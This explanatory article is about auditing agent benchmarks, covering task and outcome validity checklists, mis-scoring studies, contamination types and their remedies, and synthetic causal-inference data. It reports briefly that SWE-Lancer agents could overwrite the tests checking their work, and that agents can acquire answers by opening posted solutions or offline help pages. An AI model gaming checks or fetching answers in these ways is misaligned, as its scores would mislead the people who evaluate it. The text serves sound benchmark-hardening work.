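They began with 78 benchmarks, nearly all used by eight large AI companies to present models released between January 2024 and March 2025. From these they picked 17 that require an agent to reason or act in several steps. They combined good practices from those 17 with known faults in earlier benchmarks, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

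The first part of the checklist covers task validity. Developers should specify the software versions the agent will use, clear files from earlier runs, keep the stored answers out of the agent's reach and check that those answers are correct. They should also investigate odd results from trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible. If they succeed only on the hardest tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

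The outcome validity checks in the second part depend on the kind of response. For a written answer, the scoring rule should accept equivalent wording and reject a response that lists every possible answer. Developers who use a language model as a judge need evidence that its scores agree with human scores. If the answer is a number, the question should state the required format, and guessing should rarely succeed.

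The third part covers reporting. Developers should publish the data and scoring code, define the ability they are testing, estimate how much known faults affect the score, and give the statistical uncertainty. They should also report baselines, including the score of an agent that makes no real attempt.

Of the ten benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. The table shows some of the largest effects.

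| Benchmark | What the agent does | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handles customers' requests | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks designed to be impossible | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the tests that check its work | Up to 100% with no job done |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | The tests vary the input numbers but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
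| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operates a desktop computer | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench, higher than a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. The 28% figure for OSWorld looks like an upper limit because it equals the share of browser tasks that were broken (13 of 46). The agent would have had to solve all 13 to gain that much.

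Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One scoring rule searched the database log for a "sleep" command without checking that the command had run. This fault alone inflated scores by 32.5 points.

The checklist has little on where data come from. One check covers whether the stored answers are correct, and two cover contamination, through whether the developers keep a private test set and plan regular updates. No check requires them to trace a dataset to its first publication, compare copies, correct the documentation or show that the items represent a particular kind of work, so a benchmark that used the old German Credit labels could satisfy almost the whole list.

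A benchmark can pass even the check on stored answers because of its source's reputation rather than evidence that the answers are correct. SWE-Lancer received the point because its tests came from code repositories where expert developers had verified them. By the same reasoning, a textbook-based benchmark would receive the point because an econometrician wrote the book. BIRD, the database benchmark, correctly received no point, since its makers had not fully checked answers on which two annotators agreed. But each check is worth one point or none, so BIRD would have received the same mark whether it had three wrong answers or the hundreds that Jin and Zhu later found.

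### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Scoring needs its own audit, because a benchmark can mis-score a run even when the item has good data and a correct answer. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

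Of the 150 failures, 16 (10.7%) were successes that the scoring rule had rejected, and 7 (4.7%) came from broken tasks. One of the broken tasks was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and the same rates apply to its 60 failures. About 6.4 of them should have been passes and 2.8 should not have counted, so its corrected score is

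(40 + 6.4) / (100 − 2.8) ≈ 48%.

The rates are uncertain, since the four judges considered anywhere from 8% to 20% of verdicts wrong on the 104 runs they all reviewed. The type of answer also mattered. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks particular fields in a company's records, but five among 23 failures on WebArena, which partly relies on matching text. Textbook items with a single numeric answer are more like WorkArena's, provided the question makes clear which number is required.

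Dong and colleagues looked only at failures. *Veritas* (2026) covers the scoring programs of six benchmarks and reports that they are too lenient more often than they are too strict. In one of the benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam, 27 of the 82 audited tasks had a scoring program that accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

### A procedure for teaching datasets

For a benchmark built on teaching data, the developer also has to check the source. The table lists seven steps and applies them to the labour force item. The steps are ordered so that the developer deals with errors in the data before spending money on agents. Relabelling an item means keeping it but correcting its description or narrowing the claim it supports.

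| Step | Keep the item if | Relabel it if | Drop it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the dataset to its first publication | The file and its description match Mroz's 1987 study | The description leaves out who was surveyed | Nobody can establish what the columns mean |
| 2. Compare copies | The agent's file and the stored answer come from the same copy | They come from different copies, and the right file is available | Copies disagree on values that affect the answer, and no original settles it |
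| 3. Recompute the answer | Analysts get 0.2212 from the question and file alone | They get 0.2212 only when told which terms to include | They cannot reproduce it even then |
| 4. Run memorization tests | The model recalls nothing, and no corpus search has found the data | The model recalls rows, the coefficient or the standard model | The item is to predict outcomes that the model can recite |
| 5. Run no-data and altered-data controls | Agents fail without the file and solve the altered versions | Some agents pass without the file but also solve the altered versions | Agents give 0.2212 when the altered file has a different answer |
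| 6. Tabulate coverage | The target work includes such regressions in about this proportion | The benchmark has too many of them, so each should count for less | The target work has none |
| 7. Report by source | Textbook and new items give similar scores | The scores differ, or there are no new items for comparison | This step gives no reason to drop an item |

The developer first has to trace the data and the answer separately. The data go back to Mroz's article, but 0.2212 comes from an online course, so the article's reputation is not evidence that the number is correct. The item's description should also specify that the women in the data were white, married and aged 30 to 60.

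Besides counting rows, a developer comparing copies should confirm that 428 women worked and 325 did not, compare the range of every column, and then match the rows themselves. After choosing a copy, the developer can publish its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so that others can confirm they have the same copy.

For the third step, two analysts should answer the question from the file without seeing the stored solution, because rerunning that solution would repeat its mistakes. Independent work also reveals analysis choices that the question doesn't specify. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes such choices in reference programs for biology tasks. One program adjusted for patients' sex, and another left out two samples, an omission the expert reviewers had missed. The labour force item has the same defect if its question only asks how education relates to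 working, because the stored answer depends on six other terms.

Language models can do some of this checking cheaply. In the same study, five models together audited 50 biology tasks for less than $15 and found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had corrected. The best single model found 13. People still have to review what the models report. Reviewers who checked 56 major faults from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* fully agreed with 73% of them.

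The developer should then check that the scoring rule accepts the reference answer. *Veritas* tried to test 70 suspected faults, but 31 of the tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on the paper's system. The rule should also reject the results of deliberately wrong analyses, such as a logit that leaves out family income. If such a result passes because of rounding to one decimal place, the item needs a narrower tolerance.

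Removing faulty tasks can change a benchmark's overall score considerably. In DABstep, a benchmark for data-analysis agents, removing every task the automated audit flagged raised the average score by about 13 points. Some of that rise could come from removing tasks that were hard rather than faulty, so developers should publish the score both before and after removal.

The memorization tests in the fourth step should cover every circulating version of the data and include direct questions about the published coefficient and the usual list of variables. Gorla and Puduppully found the rows in a training corpus, so the item should have an "exposed" label even if a model cannot recite any of them.

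The controls in the fifth step need repeated runs. If an agent never gives 0.2212 in 20 attempts without the file, it could still do so up to 14% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The wording of altered items must also match their data. If education is in months in the file, the question must be about the effect of one more month. Otherwise, a sensible agent may convert the result back to years and report 0.2212.

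Giving every agent the altered version of the item keeps the test the same for all of them, and an agent that still answers 0.2212 gets the item wrong. Dropping the item only for agents that recall the answer would mean that different agents take different tests.

Coverage is a property of the whole benchmark, so the sixth step usually changes an item's weight rather than its content. If 30 of 100 items are regressions on tidy survey files but such regressions make up only 10% of the target work, each of the 30 should count for a third of its original weight.

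In the last step, the developer reports separate scores for textbook, research and newly written items, with the number of items in each group. Suppose an agent scores 90% on 50 textbook items and 75% on 50 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/50 + 0.75 × 0.25/50) ≈ 7 percentage points,

so a 15-point gap is only just large enough to be unlikely to come from chance. A bigger gap would still have several possible causes, including a difference in difficulty.

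The published evidence is enough to apply the first four steps to the labour force item. The item needs the full description of the sample, the copy of the data with years of schooling, a question that names the logit and its seven terms, and a warning about exposure. With these changes, it should be relabelled as a test of whether an agent can carry out a specified regression, not whether it can choose one. Whether the original version can count at all depends on controls that nobody appears to have published for it.

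### Which remedies stop which leaks

Textbook solutions remain on the web even after a developer checks each item. To avoid them, the developer can collect new data, keep the test private, alter the existing data or generate synthetic data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) is useful for comparing these remedies because it divides contamination into five types according to what leaks and which remedies fail to stop it.

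| Type | What reaches the agent | Example from teaching data | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The benchmark item | Someone posts the benchmark's questions and answers | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The source from which the author wrote the item | An online course prints 0.2212 | Choosing sources that models have not seen |
| Temporal | The outcome of the event that the agent has to predict | A model trained on 2020 news "forecasts" share prices for 2020 | Using events that were undecided when training ended |
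| Distributional | The general pattern of such items | A tidy table with a yes-or-no outcome always calls for a logit | Altering or regenerating items and reporting the change in score |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The agent opens the posted UCLA solutions | Isolating the agent and reading its logs |

A textbook exercise that a developer copies word for word is derivative contamination, even though the item itself is in the training text. Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and here the textbook solution was already public. For a benchmark built on textbooks, most of the risk is therefore derivative, and a private test set does not reduce that risk.

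Method leakage falls into two of these types. The seven terms of the labour force model are derivative leakage, because they come from published analyses of that dataset. The habit of fitting a logit to any tidy table with a yes-or-no outcome is distributional leakage.

Applied to the four remedies, their definitions give the following results.

| Remedy | Direct | Derivative | Temporal | Distributional | Acquired |
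|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect on public sources |
| Newly collected data | Stops it until publication | Stops it until publication | Stops it if the events are recent enough | No effect | Stops web searches until publication |
| Altered copies | Recalled answers fail, but the method still works | Recalled answers fail, but the method still works | Stops it only if the outcome changes | Can reveal it | Published answers fail, but published methods still work |
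| Synthetic data | Stops it with each fresh set | Stops it | Stops it | Reduces it | Stops web searches, but the agent must not reach the answer files |

Keeping the test set private is the easiest remedy for contamination once a developer has written the items, but it prevents outsiders from auditing them. Zeng and colleagues could find the 18 faulty questions in QRData because the benchmark was public. As a compromise, the developer can publish a random half of the items and keep the rest private. If an agent scores higher on the public half, direct contamination is a likely cause. Similar scores do not rule out derivative contamination, because both halves come from the same textbooks.

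Newly collected data take the most work to produce and have been checked the least. Even with existing public data, *AgenticDataBench* took about four hours of expert work per item, and BIRD shows how often new answers can be wrong. New data also protect against contamination only for a short time, because models soon see data that have been published.

Altered copies are easy to make, since a program can rescale a column or reverse an outcome and then recompute the answer. Their main weakness is that the textbook's list of variables still gives the right model. An altered labour force file that spreads outside the benchmark would also add to the incorrect copies already in circulation, so the developer should label it clearly and avoid the original filename.

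Even with the web blocked, an agent can find answers that are already in the test environment, which Angulo and colleagues also count as acquired. For example, if the developer installs an R package that contains the labour force data, the package may come with a help page that includes the textbook's regression command, and an agent can read that page offline.

They also propose that anyone who publishes a score should state, for each of the five types, whether they controlled it, did not control it or do not know. None of the 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations they checked dealt with all five. The categories still need work, as two outside readers often disagreed about acquired contamination, mainly over whether it could apply to a given test at all.

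### CausalDS and synthetic data

*CausalDS*, a benchmark by Leban and colleagues, shows the benefit to developers of generating data. A program draws a graph of which variables affect which, then gives each variable an equation. In one example, a subsidy and the soil's permeability determine whether a farmer irrigates, and irrigation and permeability determine how much soil erodes. The equations produce the data table, and a language model writes the accompanying story.

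Because the program has the equations, it can calculate the effect of irrigation (X) on erosion (Y) directly:

effect = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

Here do(X = 1) means that the program makes every farmer irrigate, instead of selecting those who chose to. The difference between the two averages is the true effect, but for the labour force data, 0.2212 is an estimate and nobody knows the true value.

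Even a perfect analyst won't hit the true effect exactly, because the table has a limited number of rows and some columns contain measurement error. *CausalDS* therefore grades most numerical answers by their distance from the truth. For a single value, the error is

|estimate − true value| / (1 + s),

where s is a scale that depends on the type of task. If the true effect is 2.0, the estimate is 2.3 and s is 1, the error is 0.15.

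Some questions cannot be answered from the available data. In the irrigation story, the agent cannot see the soil's permeability, which affects both irrigation and erosion. Another variable, such as the subsidy, sometimes makes it possible to determine the effect anyway. The program checks whether the data can determine the effect, and if they cannot, the agent gets credit only for declining to answer. Agents that solved nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Textbook exercises almost always have an answer, so they rarely test whether an agent declines when it should. The German Credit question about women's default rates would test this if its stored answer were "cannot be determined".

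Known true values also let the researchers test whether agents judge their own uncertainty correctly. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the agents' intervals contained it less often. About three quarters of the intervals that missed it were centred close to it but were too narrow. On a harder exam of 200 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, more than any other model, but came fourth overall because its intervals were poor. A benchmark that compares a coefficient with a published estimate could not have detected this problem.

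The realism of *CausalDS* is much less certain. Leban and colleagues matched the mix of variable types, graph structures and other features in their main exam to collections of real data. They took some of the equations from biochemistry and from systems of logical rules, and invented others. Women's decisions about paid work may not follow equations like these. The generator adds measurement error but not the faults found in teaching datasets, such as reversed codes, false zeros or a help page that describes a different copy of the data. An agent could therefore do well on *CausalDS* and still trust the old German Credit labels.

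Developers also have to keep generating new exams, because the researchers published the answers to their main exam along with the code, and models trained later may have seen them. But anyone can use the public generator to produce thousands of practice exams, and an agent trained on those could learn the generator's patterns and score higher even on new exams. To check for this, a developer could test the same agent on unpublished data from a real randomized experiment. The experiment would give only an estimate of the true effect, but the data would come from real people rather than from the generator's equations.
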